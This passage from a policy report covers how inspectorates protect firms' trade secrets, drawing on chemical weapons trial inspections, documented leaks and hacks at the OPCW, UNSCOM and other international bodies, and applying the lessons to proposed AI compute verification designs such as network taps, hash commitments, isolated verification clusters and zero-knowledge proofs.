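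| Residue in a valve or seal | Other products made with the same equipment | Analyse samples on site, and only for listed chemicals | The firm must trust the instrument and its settings |
| Pipework and piping diagrams | Flow rates and other process conditions | Lock the diagrams up at the plant | Inspectors remember what they have seen |
| Production records | Yields, customers and the mix of products | Keep separate accounts for listed chemicals | Inspectors may want the full records to check the separate ones |

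The agency considered records the greatest risk. If a plant makes a dozen products with the same equipment and only one involves a listed chemical, separate accounts for that product would help keep information about the others confidential. But inspectors can't tell from those accounts whether the firm has left something out. If they insist on seeing all the records, the firm will have paid for separate accounts without keeping the rest confidential.

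Most of the physical measures are cheap. Tape over a gauge may work as well as a specially built screen, and staff can turn a drum so its label faces the wall. The agency warned that companies without a careful plan would tend to protect too much and spend money unnecessarily. It also proposed that the government hold more trial inspections at commercial plants, so that officials and plant staff could practise.

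### Protections that governments tried out

In the second American trial inspection (United States 1990), the host company installed a locked container for documents that inspectors would need on later visits. The final Confidentiality Annex allows the same kind of storage. No confidential drawings, piping diagrams or operating procedures left the site, but the inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, and a page of calculations may contain the yield.

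Britain tried another approach, random selective access, in four trials at military sites. Inspectors see only a random selection of the rooms or objects at a site, so the owner cannot know in advance which ones to clear. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reports that Britain concluded this could work even at nuclear weapons storage sites without revealing the state's secrets.

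If a site has 100 similar rooms, inspectors might be allowed to enter ten of them, chosen at random. If the owner has hidden weapons in 20 rooms, the inspectors have about a 90% chance of opening at least one of them. If the weapons are all in one room, the chance is only 10%. Random access keeps most of the site private and is likely to expose a large violation, but it can easily miss a small one. It is also less useful at a chemical plant with a single production line, because the inspectors have to see the line that contains the secrets. A data centre with thousands of identical racks is more like the site with 100 rooms.

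In two trials, including the one at Monsanto, the United States also tested a step-by-step method that East Germany had proposed. Inspectors start with the least intrusive checks and go further only if these leave doubts. At the dye plant, for instance, they might begin with a tour and a summary of thiodiglycol stocks, and ask for customer records only if the figures did not add up. An honest firm with tidy accounts would reveal very little. But a dishonest firm can prepare for the first stage and hope never to reach the second.

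According to Greco, several trial reports found that disputes over secrets were easier to settle quickly when inspectors and hosts cooperated. Cooper's late 1990 article *Inspections on Request* argues that making inspectors' work difficult is the wrong way to protect classified information, and recommends a practical working relationship between the chief inspector and the hosts. This is sensible advice, but cooperation is easier in a trial, where everyone wants the treaty to work and expects no accusation at the end. Cooperation can also put secrets at risk, because a plant manager who likes the inspectors may answer questions they didn't need to ask.

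### Samples from outside the building

*Environmental sampling and analysis in support of NTI-3*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a separate experiment in the Monsanto trial with samples of soil, water and air. The organisers wanted to know whether such samples could identify the process inside a plant, and how far from the building inspectors could collect useful ones. If samples from a ditch were good enough, inspectors might not have to enter the production area.

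The team chose three substances from the plant's process streams as markers. Isopropylamine was the marker for air. The other two were 4-nitrophenol, which the plant used to make the painkiller acetaminophen, and an intermediate in glyphosate production. Livermore took no part in the air sampling or the analysis for isopropylamine.

This design can show whether inspectors would detect a known process, but it is a much weaker test of whether they would learn trade secrets. The chemists knew which substances to look for, and these belonged to well-known products. Even a clear trace of the glyphosate intermediate far from the building would mainly confirm that Monsanto made glyphosate, which its competitors already knew. It would not reveal the temperature, the yield or the price Monsanto paid for its raw materials. Testing secrecy would have meant giving the samples to a competitor's chemists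 without a list of substances and seeing what they could find out, including any unusual catalyst or impurity.

Sampling could be fairly safe for a firm's secrets if the analysis covers only listed chemicals. The instrument would compare each sample with a library of those chemicals and report only the matches. But if inspectors take the sample away, a laboratory can run a full analysis later, and the firm depends on the rules for handling samples. The firm has even less control over samples from outside its fence, where a competitor can collect soil or water without any treaty.

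### Inspectors from abroad

Ross and colleagues note that the trials they studied involved only citizens of the host country. They expected international teams to need interpreters and more detailed procedures. For trade secrets, trials differ even more from real inspections. Monsanto's spy worked for Monsanto, so the company risked nothing by letting him try to learn its secrets. The joint German–British inspections seem to be only a partial exception, because the two countries were allies.

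Some foreign visits were more like real inspections. In the year before June 1991, delegations from the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, visited two commercial chemical plants there, an Akzo plant in West Virginia and DuPont's Chambers Works in New Jersey, under an agreement between the two governments. But these visits were arranged, and a delegation that expects to be watched may behave better than an inspector who has been coming for years.

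British drug inspectors were already carrying out real inspections, rather than trials, at a few pharmaceutical plants in the United States. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, American companies that wanted to sell certain sterile medicines in Britain had to admit inspectors from the British Medicines Control Agency. The companies had one to two months' notice and paid for the inspection, and the agency needed their permission to release any information. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state rather than the company gives that permission. The drug makers also gained access to the British market by admitting the inspectors, and could presumably give up those sales if they thought the risk too high.

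The choice of sites also matters. Host companies volunteered, and a company with an unusually valuable or poorly protected process had good reason not to. The Office of Technology Assessment thought small specialty firms had the most to lose, because some depend on a single reaction or product and just seeing the equipment might reveal their advantage. Many plants outside the United States, by contrast, used older processes that were already widely known. A trial at one of those plants would probably have exposed few secrets, however careless the inspectors were.

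### Bribes, memory and time

A trial inspection lasting a few days can show which rooms and records would reveal secrets, but not whether someone will later pay an inspector for them. The Office of Technology Assessment tried to assess that risk by comparing ways of stealing a secret. A company or government that used an inspector would need that person to be on the right team, visit the right plant and know what to look for, all while escorts watched. Hiring, bribing or blackmailing a current or former employee of the plant would almost certainly be easier. The agency concluded that inspections might increase the existing threat of industrial espionage only marginally.

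A 1992 survey gives this argument some support. A committee of the American Society for Industrial Security sent questionnaires to 5,000 companies, of which 246 replied, including 11 from the chemical industry. Eight of those 11 had suffered attempts to steal their information, with 21 incidents in total. Current or former employees were involved in 37% of the incidents. Six of the incidents cost the companies a total of $86.25 million. With so few companies, the percentages mean little, and victims were probably more likely to reply. But chemical companies clearly had leaks to worry about before international inspections began.

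How much inspectors add to the risk of a leak depends on how well a firm guards its secrets from its own staff. If hundreds of employees know a recipe, five inspectors hardly change the risk. If an AI company lets only a few people near its model weights and watches them closely, an inspector with a copy could become the easiest person for a thief to approach. Better security inside the company therefore makes the inspectorate a larger share of the remaining risk.

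The agency was also concerned about inspectors who had no plan to spy. One might come across something valuable and later offer it to a former employer, or mention it to colleagues over dinner. Such leaks can take years to discover. The chemical company Rohm and Haas spent more than five years investigating the theft of a latex paint formula before tracing it to an Australian competitor. A trial that ended with a report after a few months would have missed a leak like that.

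A mock inspection of an AI data centre could borrow the Monsanto design and improve on it. The organisers could assign one inspector to steal secrets while carrying out normal inspection duties. The cables between the chips might reveal as much as the pipework in a chemical plant, and a screen showing how busy the chips are could be as useful as an instrument panel. Outside engineers could then try to reconstruct the company's training method from the spy's notes. Six months later, the organisers could question the other inspectors without their notes to find out how much they remembered and whether it would help a competitor.

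## Leaks and breaches on record

The OPCW has inspected commercial plants since 1997, and there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a company losing secrets through it. The best-known leaks from international bodies concern war, espionage and nuclear programmes. They still matter to firms, because the staff, member governments and computer networks that failed to protect state secrets may also handle companies' confidential papers. Governments have lost company data too, and some of those losses are better documented than any at an inspectorate.

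### What the OPCW counts

Governments made ten known errors in handling confidential OPCW information in 2024, down from 25 the year before. The OPCW's annual report says the fall followed training for National Authorities. The report does not describe the errors, which may have ranged from something as trivial as a missing label to exposing a firm's declaration to people with no right to see it.

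Nobody can calculate an error rate from these numbers, because the report's confidentiality chapter omits the volume of classified material that the OPCW or its members handled. It also omits the number of breaches by the Secretariat's own staff that the OPCW suspected or confirmed. Alleged breaches belong in the Director-General's separate report on confidentiality. The published count therefore covers mistakes on the state route but not breaches by the staff who would receive a firm's data on the direct route.

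The OPCW publishes some evidence about the state of its physical security. In December 2021 protesters forced their way into its headquarters. By the end of 2024 it had rebuilt the entrance lobby with new turnstiles and glass barriers, but it still needed €6 million of work to meet the United Nations' minimum security standards. That work included a new perimeter fence and better intrusion detection, which together would cost €3 million. The Netherlands, as host country, had agreed to contribute €1 million of that €3 million.

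The OPCW is also behind schedule in updating some of its software. According to its *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (2025), it planned to finish modernising the industry module of its Verification Information System by the end of 2023, but had completed only 10% by then. It set a new target of 60% for 2024 and reached 40%, partly because it was short of staff. Old software is usually harder to protect, though not necessarily insecure, and the delay shows how security and maintenance compete with other work for a small budget.

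### Why silence proves little

A firm that finds its process in use at a competitor's plant may blame a former employee and never suspect the inspectors. If it does suspect an inspector, it may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors, and its government may prefer to settle the matter privately. Even a determined company can need years to trace a leak, as Rohm and Haas did after the theft of its paint formula.

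Several leaks could have occurred without any becoming public. As a rough calculation, suppose one plant visit in 500 leads to a leak. At the present rate of 200 industry inspections a year, 20 years of visits would produce eight leaks. If each had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, the chance that none did would be 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%. Hundreds of leaks would be much harder to reconcile with the public record, because at the same rate of discovery some of them would almost certainly have come out.

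The Confidentiality Commission's record has the same weakness. The news list on the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page includes no cases, but a leak that nobody noticed, or that a government chose not to pursue, would not appear there.

Official assurances are not much better evidence. In May 2018 the Deputy Director-General, Hamid Ali Rao, told the Commission that the OPCW's procedures meant states could be sure their information was "fully protected at all times" (OPCW, 2018). Less than a month earlier, Dutch officials had caught Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the organisation's Wi-Fi network. The public did not learn of this until October.

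Information can also stay classified after it has become public. The OPCW's report for 2024 uses only "a State Party" for one country that declared chemical weapons, because that country has asked for its name to be treated as Highly Protected. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, part of an online book about chemical attacks in Syria, identifies it as South Korea. A firm's file could likewise remain classified at the OPCW long after its competitors know what it contains.

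### The Douma documents

The best-documented leak by inspectors concerned a suspected chemical attack in Syria, not trade secrets. On 7 April 2018, an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, then a rebel-held town near Damascus. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which investigated whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, published its final report in March 2019. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon.

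In May 2019 a group of academics who doubted this account published a leaked 15-page paper by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson had studied two gas cylinders at the scene and considered them more likely to have been placed there by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which implied that rebels might have staged the attack. A second inspector, Brendan Whelan, who had served on the Fact-Finding Mission and left the OPCW in August 2018, later told a sympathetic panel in Brussels that the organisation had manipulated the evidence. WikiLeaks then published internal documents.

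The Director-General, Fernando Arias, had opened an inquiry under the OPCW's breach procedure. Between July 2019 and February 2020, outside investigators interviewed 29 witnesses and examined documents, electronic records and audio recordings. The OPCW's statement, reprinted in Diplomat Magazine as *OPCW’s Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties to the Chemical Weapons* (2020), calls the two men Inspector A and Inspector B. The investigators found that both had disclosed Highly Protected information to people who had no need to know it, and described the breaches as serious, deliberate and premeditated.

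Henderson's conduct shows how such information can leave an organisation without a break-in. According to Al-Bab, he engaged university professors to help him study the cylinders, although the mission leader had told him not to contact outsiders. He visited them twice while on leave. The professors thought they were working for the OPCW, but never dealt with anyone there except Henderson. He gave them a USB drive, and the investigators later found Highly Protected information on it. A senior official had also given him written permission for the work, apparently without knowing about the mission leader's instruction.

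This case is a more useful warning for firms than the argument over Douma. The inspector wanted outside expertise for an honest purpose, and the professors had no obvious reason to doubt him. Once the files were on a portable drive, strict classification could not prevent the disclosure. Someone checking a declaration about an AI model might consult a former university colleague in the same way.

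The investigators did not have enough evidence to establish that either Henderson or Whelan had passed Henderson's paper to the academics who published it. They knew Henderson had written it, and could identify at least seven colleagues with no need to know to whom he had shown it. Henderson declined an interview, and Whelan replied with questions about the inquiry's procedure and scope. A firm trying to trace a stolen recipe would usually have less evidence to start from, because a competitor would not publish the recipe online with the inspector's name on it.

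### What the employment tribunal decided

The OPCW censured Whelan and barred him from working for it again. He appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a court in Geneva that hears disputes between international organisations and their staff, and won. The case became widely known on 30 April 2026, but Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* reports that the tribunal had ruled about six months earlier.

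According to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, the tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 and ordered it to pay €20,000 in moral damages and €2,000 in costs. Whelan had originally asked for €350,000. The tribunal found that the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges and had denied him due process. L'Antidiplomatico's *Douma. L'OPCW condannata per diffamazione*, an Italian article that takes Whelan's side, adds that the OPCW never gave him the full investigation report. The other accounts describe an employment case decided on procedure, although the Italian article's headline refers to a conviction for defamation.

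The judgment did not settle what happened in Douma and, as these accounts describe it, did not establish whether Whelan had respected the confidentiality rules. Even when an employee has broken a rule, the employer can lose if it punished them without telling them what they were accused of. The accounts also disagree about the investigation report. L'Antidiplomatico says the OPCW must remove it from its website, while Al-Bab says the tribunal appears to have called for its withdrawal, and found it still online after the ruling became known.

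Whelan makes a broader accusation in *OPCW admits it suppressed key dissenter in Douma chemical cover-up*. He says that German toxicologists had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths, and that the final report omitted their opinion. He wrote to Arias about this in March 2019. Arias replied in June, reminding him of his secrecy agreement but not addressing the criticism. Whelan then emailed two former colleagues who had met the toxicologists with him. He learned in the tribunal proceedings that a senior official had told the two that the Director-General's instructions were to "not engage with this person".

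The OPCW argued before the tribunal that Whelan's letters contained details from the toxicologists that it had classified as Highly Protected and left out of the final report. ScheerPost's *Highly Protected OPCW confirms it buried critical evidence in Syria chemical weapons* (2026) treats this as an admission of censorship. The OPCW's argument confirms that the final report lacked some of the toxicologists' information, but it does not show that the report's conclusion was wrong. The mission did most of its work after Whelan had left, and the OPCW says he had only part of the evidence. Al-Bab adds that he and the other drafters had agreed in writing to the interim report of July 2018.

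Sources also disagree about what the OPCW punished him for. Whelan says it sanctioned him over the leaked engineering paper, and L'Antidiplomatico reports that it changed its accusation once the case reached the tribunal. But according to Al-Bab's summary, the 2020 investigation had already found too little evidence that he leaked the paper, and had criticised him for approaching OPCW staff about confidential matters. The later accusation was therefore not entirely new, though the OPCW may not have explained it to him clearly enough at the time.

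The case is discouraging for firms whichever side is right. If Whelan broke the rules, the OPCW's own procedural mistakes undid its penalty after almost six years. If he did not, the OPCW used rules meant to protect secrets to punish someone who was complaining about a report. "Highly Protected" can cover both a company's flow diagram and an expert opinion that embarrasses the organisation, so readers cannot tell from the label alone whose interest it protects.

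Unlike someone selling a recipe, both inspectors said they were defending sound science, and neither seems to have been paid for the documents. Few inspectors would feel a moral duty to publish a dye maker's catalyst, but an inspector of AI developers who thought superiors were hiding evidence of a dangerous model might well feel a duty to publish it, and that evidence could include the developer's test results or methods. A trusted way to raise concerns inside the inspectorate would protect firms as well as inspectors.

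### Russia and the Skripal report

Member states have used confidential material from inspections for their own purposes, usually with less risk of punishment than an inspector faces. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to help identify the poison. A laboratory at Spiez, Switzerland, was one of those that tested the samples.

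On 14 April the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly quoted the Spiez laboratory's confidential report. He said the laboratory had found traces of BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people, and suggested that BZ, not the nerve agent named by Britain and the OPCW, had poisoned the Skripals. Al-Bab recounts that the OPCW explained a few days later that the BZ had nothing to do with the Skripals and came from a control sample it had sent to check that the laboratories were working properly.

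How Russia obtained the report is not publicly known. An official may have passed it on, or Russian intelligence may have stolen it, since Russian agents had also been spying on the Spiez laboratory. The OPCW seems to have imposed no public penalty. Arias, who became Director-General that July, later told the Executive Council that it was not in the organisation's interest to argue with member states in public.

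Lavrov made a misleading claim by quoting one true detail, and the OPCW had to reveal something about its quality control to correct him. A state could do the same to an AI company by publishing one alarming evaluation result without the test conditions. The company might then have to accept the damage or disclose more about its model. A correction would probably attract less attention than the original claim.

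Russia may also have had early access to Henderson's paper. On 26 April 2019, more than two weeks before the paper appeared online, Russia sent the OPCW a letter with similar arguments and some sentences of nearly the same structure. Al-Bab compares the two texts and infers that Russia had probably seen the paper. The similarities are suggestive, though both texts could have drawn on a common source. If the inference is right, the paper had leaked before it was published, and Russia was able to use it before the OPCW knew how widely it had spread.

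### American intelligence and the inspectors in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) looked for banned weapons in Iraq from 1991 to 1998. Governments lent it much of its staff and equipment, and some inspectors had backgrounds in intelligence. In 1999 Barton Gellman reported in *The Washington Post* that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on the Iraqi military.

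UNSCOM had agreed to intercept Iraqi communications to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons. According to Gellman, the United States went further and, without telling UNSCOM, hid its own listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from the inspectors' cameras. American officials said their intelligence work had supported the inspections. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied having let governments use UNSCOM for their own espionage.

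An inspectorate's office secrecy rules do not protect against equipment like this, because the data never reach its offices. A state that supplied cameras or network monitors for AI data centres could try the same thing. Even firms that trusted every inspector would have reason to ask who had built the equipment and whether their own engineers could examine it.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new commission whose inspectors were United Nations employees. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to trade inspection results for it. Paying inspectors from an international budget makes them less dependent on their home governments, but a government can still secretly recruit an inspector. Any inspectorate that needs tips from national intelligence agencies will also face some pressure to give something in return.

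Iraq also provides a rare example involving company information. In December 2002 it gave the new commission a declaration of about 12,000 pages, which named foreign companies that had supplied its weapons programmes. The five permanent members of the Security Council received complete copies, while the ten elected members received a version without the suppliers' names. Within two weeks of the declaration's delivery, the Berlin newspaper *Die Tageszeitung* published the names of German and other companies that it said were in the full version.

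The public had a strong interest in knowing who had supplied Iraq, which complicates the view that this leak harmed honest business. Still, the information was a list of commercial relationships, and editing some of the copies did not keep it secret. It was also hard to know whom to blame, because five governments, Iraq and the inspectors all held the complete text.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

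In June 2025 Iranian officials and state media accused the IAEA of passing the names of nuclear scientists to Israel, which killed several leading scientists in air strikes that month. They also claimed that the Agency's latest report on Iran had prepared the way for the attack. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, rejected the idea that a report had caused the war and said its contents were not new.

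Iran's claim about the names remains unproven. Israel had other ways to identify the scientists, including its own intelligence and the scientists' publications, so their deaths do not show that the IAEA leaked anything. But the IAEA can hardly prove that none of its current or former staff ever passed on a name. Any inspectorate that handles valuable information will have this problem when someone else uses similar information.

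In a May 2025 report, the IAEA said it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential Agency documents. An inspected state that knows what inspectors suspect can prepare its answers and hide what they have not yet found. A company would gain the same advantage from reading an inspectorate's files on itself, and might also find its competitors' papers.

Iran suspended cooperation with the Agency in early July, after the war, and the inspectors who were still in the country left. The accusations were only part of the reason, but they show that a government that already wants to keep inspectors out can use a suspected leak as an argument, whether or not the leak took place. AI firms that disliked a treaty could do the same, so an inspectorate would need records good enough to disprove at least some false accusations.

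### Intruders

In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The boot of their parked hire car contained an antenna and other equipment for intercepting Wi-Fi traffic. The Netherlands expelled them at once. Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director-general, said the organisation had been a target before, according to Al-Bab.

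Breaking into the OPCW's Wi-Fi could have exposed staff passwords and given access to other systems, but it would not have opened files on computers isolated from the network. The operation failed because a national intelligence service was watching the officers. The OPCW has no such service of its own. An AI inspectorate would likewise probably need a host country with a capable intelligence service, and would have to trust that country.

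Other intruders have been more successful. The table lists confirmed intrusions at international bodies that hold sensitive information about people, governments or companies.

| Body | Date | What the intruders reached | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | 2012 | An old server with contact details of outside experts | Hackers posted the details online |
| World Anti-Doping Agency | 2016 | Athletes' confidential medical exemptions | Hackers published records of well-known athletes |
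| United Nations offices in Geneva and Vienna | 2019 | Dozens of servers | The full extent of the loss is not public |
| European Medicines Agency | 2020 | Documents on COVID-19 vaccines | Some appeared online |
| International Criminal Court | 2023 | The court's information systems | The court described the attack as espionage |

The European Medicines Agency, the European Union's drug regulator, is the closest parallel to an inspectorate that holds company secrets. Intruders reached some of the documents on its server that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted to get permission to sell their vaccine. Nobody had broken into the companies' own systems. Part of the stolen material appeared online in January 2021. The agency said that someone had altered some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines.

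The World Anti-Doping Agency, which oversees drug testing in sport, is also a kind of inspectorate. Hackers got in through an account set up for the Rio Olympics, which shows how a partner organisation's access can become a weak point. The agency had recently exposed state-sponsored doping in Russia, and Western governments attributed the intrusion to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. An inspectorate that annoys a powerful government may thus put at risk the files of people who have nothing to do with the dispute.

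The United Nations did not announce the 2019 intrusion. *The New Humanitarian*, a news organisation, revealed it in January 2020 from an internal document and reported that most staff had not been told. The UN's immunity exempted it from national laws that require companies to report data breaches. A treaty could require an AI inspectorate to warn every affected firm within days. This would cost little and would at least let firms change passwords, tell their insurers or look for copies.

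### From state secrets to business secrets

The public record contains far more political leaks than commercial ones because people who leak for political reasons usually want publicity, while someone who buys a commercial secret, such as a catalyst recipe, wants as few people as possible to know. The record is therefore probably a misleading guide to how common each kind of leak is.

The methods used in these breaches matter more than the information targeted, because a portable drive, a hidden transmitter or a stolen password can be used to steal a customer list as easily as a sample analysis. The likely thieves differ, however. A dye maker's secret is worth money to a few competitors, but Russia is unlikely to send four intelligence officers to steal it.

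AI data are more likely than most chemical firms' data to attract the kind of adversary that targeted the OPCW, because model weights are useful to foreign armies as well as to competitors. The record of espionage against inspectorates is therefore a better guide for AI developers than for most chemical firms. For the same reason, AI developers' own governments would probably be more interested in protecting the data or in keeping a copy.

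### What governments have lost

National governments have also failed to protect companies' confidential information. According to published accounts, the US Environmental Protection Agency mistakenly released the formula of Monsanto's herbicide Roundup in 1982 in response to a lawyer's freedom-of-information request.

Outsiders have also made money from stolen files. In 2016 hackers broke into the electronic filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They took companies' unpublished earnings announcements, which traders used to buy and sell shares. The SEC later charged several people and said that they had traded ahead of at least 157 announcements, for a profit of at least $4.1 million. The SEC could measure the gain because trades leave records, but the sale of a chemical recipe or a training method might not leave a comparable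 record.

More recently, in January 2024, intruders got into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. American companies had used it to describe the dangerous chemicals on their sites and their plans for protecting them. The agency found no evidence that the intruders had removed data, but in June it warned companies that the intruders might have seen site security plans and vulnerability assessments, which would be more useful to a saboteur than to a business rival.

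Courts can lose secrets too. In January 2021 the US federal judiciary announced an apparent compromise of its electronic filing system, which held sealed documents. Courts began to accept the most sensitive documents only on paper or on a secure device such as a USB drive. Companies that sue over stolen trade secrets often have to file those secrets under seal, so suing over one leak can expose them to another.

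These cases show that routing company data through governments does not keep it safe, but they do not show whether governments or international bodies lose it more often. Governments hold far more of it. They also have inspectors general, legislatures and disclosure laws that expose losses, while immunity allows an international organisation to keep quiet. The chemical companies waited about five months to learn of the January 2024 intrusion, but firms whose data is on an international body's server may have no right to be told of a breach.

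## AI verification designs that leave the secrets with the firm

Several proposals for AI treaties aim to avoid leaks from an inspectorate's files by keeping model weights, training code and customers' data in the firm's buildings and giving inspectors only the result of a check. The OPCW partly does this when it leaves a plant's drawings in a locked cabinet on site, but its inspectors still read the drawings, whereas computers would do most of the reading under the AI proposals.

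Cankaya describes one such system from start to finish in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes in the paper. The design is based on the deliberately harsh assumptions that a government and its AI companies may work together to cheat, and that the rival government checking them may work with its own companies to steal the inspected companies' secrets.

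### Committing to a record without showing it

The system relies on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, but with a capital H the string begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the slightest change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

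A firm can commit itself to a record by giving the verifier the record's hash. Suppose that on Monday it sends the hash of a log that records a group of chips as having spent the day answering customers' questions. If the firm rewrites the log before the verifier asks for it on Friday, the hashes will not match. But the log may already have been false when the firm hashed it, so the verifier still needs some independent evidence of what the chips did.

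Hashes also protect short, predictable records poorly. If a record can contain only "training" or "service", the verifier can hash both words and see which hash matches. A firm can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it.

### From the cable to the verdict

In Cankaya's design, the independent evidence comes from network taps, which copy the traffic on the cables that connect a group of AI chips to the outside world. For chips that serve customers, the group could be as small as a few hundred. Each tap hashes the traffic in batches without interpreting it, and its circuits are fixed, so it has no software to attack.

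The tap signs the hashes and sends them to the verifier through an optical fibre. A glass splitter gives the firm the same signal, so the firm can hash its own copy of the traffic and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The firm's equipment also converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes any message hidden in the light's timing or colour. The firm keeps the traffic and a list of what it claims each stretch of hashes represents.

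Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The firm feeds the matching records into an isolated room in its own data centre, which contains at least three small computer clusters from different suppliers. The firm's side trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party, which could be an international inspectorate, trusts the third.

This arrangement does not require a chip that both sides trust, which Cankaya considers almost impossible to achieve between rival states. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing its chemical make-up, without adding any part that an inspector could see. Three decades of work on nuclear treaties have produced only very simple electronics that both sides might accept. The parts that both sides must inspect, such as the glass splitters, contain no electronics.

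Each cluster checks the records against the hashes and then repeats the work. If the firm claims that a particular model gave a customer an answer, the cluster runs that model on the same question and compares the answers. It then applies the treaty's rules, for instance by checking that the model is on an approved list. A result leaves the room only if the clusters' results match. If they find no problem, the result can be just a list of the hashes they checked, so the verifier does not learn what the customer asked or how the model works.

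The firm fails the check if a record is missing or does not match its hash. An answer that the clusters cannot reproduce is harder to interpret, because the firm may have lied or the mismatch may be accidental. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so the same model can give slightly different results if the chips add the numbers in a different order. The firm therefore has to record details such as the chip type, the software version and how many requests the chips handled together. With these details, Cankaya has reproduced the exact calculations of a model with four billion parameters, though a leading model may be hundreds of times larger.

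### What the design still gives away

The clusters need the model weights to repeat the firm's work. A computer that the verifier chose and programmed handles the weights inside the firm's building, although the inspectorate does not receive a copy. Cankaya acknowledges that even a few leaked bits could matter in this setup.

A pass or fail result carries one bit of information. At 300 results a day, smuggling out one terabyte of weights would take about 73 million years, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a day. The other clusters make such leaks difficult because they know what each result should be and block any that differs. A dishonest cluster can still send a signal by failing on purpose, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

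The hashes probably also reveal some confidential business information. If each hash covers a fixed amount of traffic, the verifier can count them to see how busy the chips are, and a rival might guess from the count when a new product is selling well. This is a much smaller loss than leaking the weights.

The firm also has to keep records that it might otherwise delete. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing customers' data would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running a model on it. Privacy is the greater difficulty, since some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep their data. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data for only a few days, or letting large customers store their own. Cankaya would prefer long storage so that better software can later find old violations, though this would also leave more data for a thief to steal.

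### How many records to check

The verifier can learn a lot from a small sample. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, if 1% are false, the chance that 100 checks all miss them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the verifier would catch the firm about 63% of the time.

| Records checked | Chance of a catch if 1% are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false |
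|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The total number of records makes practically no difference. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips answering about 17 billion requests a day. A daily sample of 300 would expose one request in 57 million, which is reassuring for customers. But if just one of those requests violated the treaty, the sample would have only a one-in-57-million chance of including it. Sampling therefore suits limits on large-scale work much better than bans on rare uses.

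The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If half of the false records would pass the clusters' checks, the chance of catching at least one with 300 checks and 1% false records falls from 95% to about 78%. Work that bypasses the taps is never sampled, so the design needs guards, sealed rooms and sensors to stop the chips from communicating by radio or through power lines.

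Cankaya argues that a moderate chance of detection is enough to deter a state that wants its cheating to stay secret, because one discovery would expose it. This works only if the discovery is convincing. If one honest record in 1,000 fails because of a glitch, 3,000 daily checks will produce about three false alarms a day, and a cheater can claim that its own failed check is one of them. Investigating an alarm may also require the firm to show more of its records, so a verifier that wanted secrets could use false alarms as an excuse to ask for them.

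### Proofs without a shared room

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the isolated room. They let a firm prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it, so the verifier's computer would never receive the weights.

The published system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model on a single chip, or about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya calculates that 100 of the 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests were false. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance, if proving time keeps growing as slowly as it did in zkLLM's tests.

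These figures suggest the method is affordable, but it is incomplete. Current proofs do not reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips, and they usually reveal the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), which some developers also keep secret.

### Sealed chips and a neutral data centre

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues propose moving the sensitive checks to a neutral data centre that both sides build, guard and inspect. The firm would first commit to its records and later send them to the centre, where neither side could read them. The firm's data would therefore leave its premises, whereas under Cankaya's plan they stay, but the two governments would have one very secure building to watch instead of a room in every large data centre. Cankaya concedes that each additional room is another place where secrets could leak.

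The commitments could come from new network hardware, much like Cankaya's taps, or from confidential computing, a security feature of some existing chips that protects data while a program is using it. Both sides can read the program first, and the chip then signs the result to confirm that it ran only that program.

Confidential computing has had the most practical use of all these techniques. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which jointly inspected code ran on private data from more than one organisation. The verifier may need secrecy as much as the firm does, because a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a firm that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

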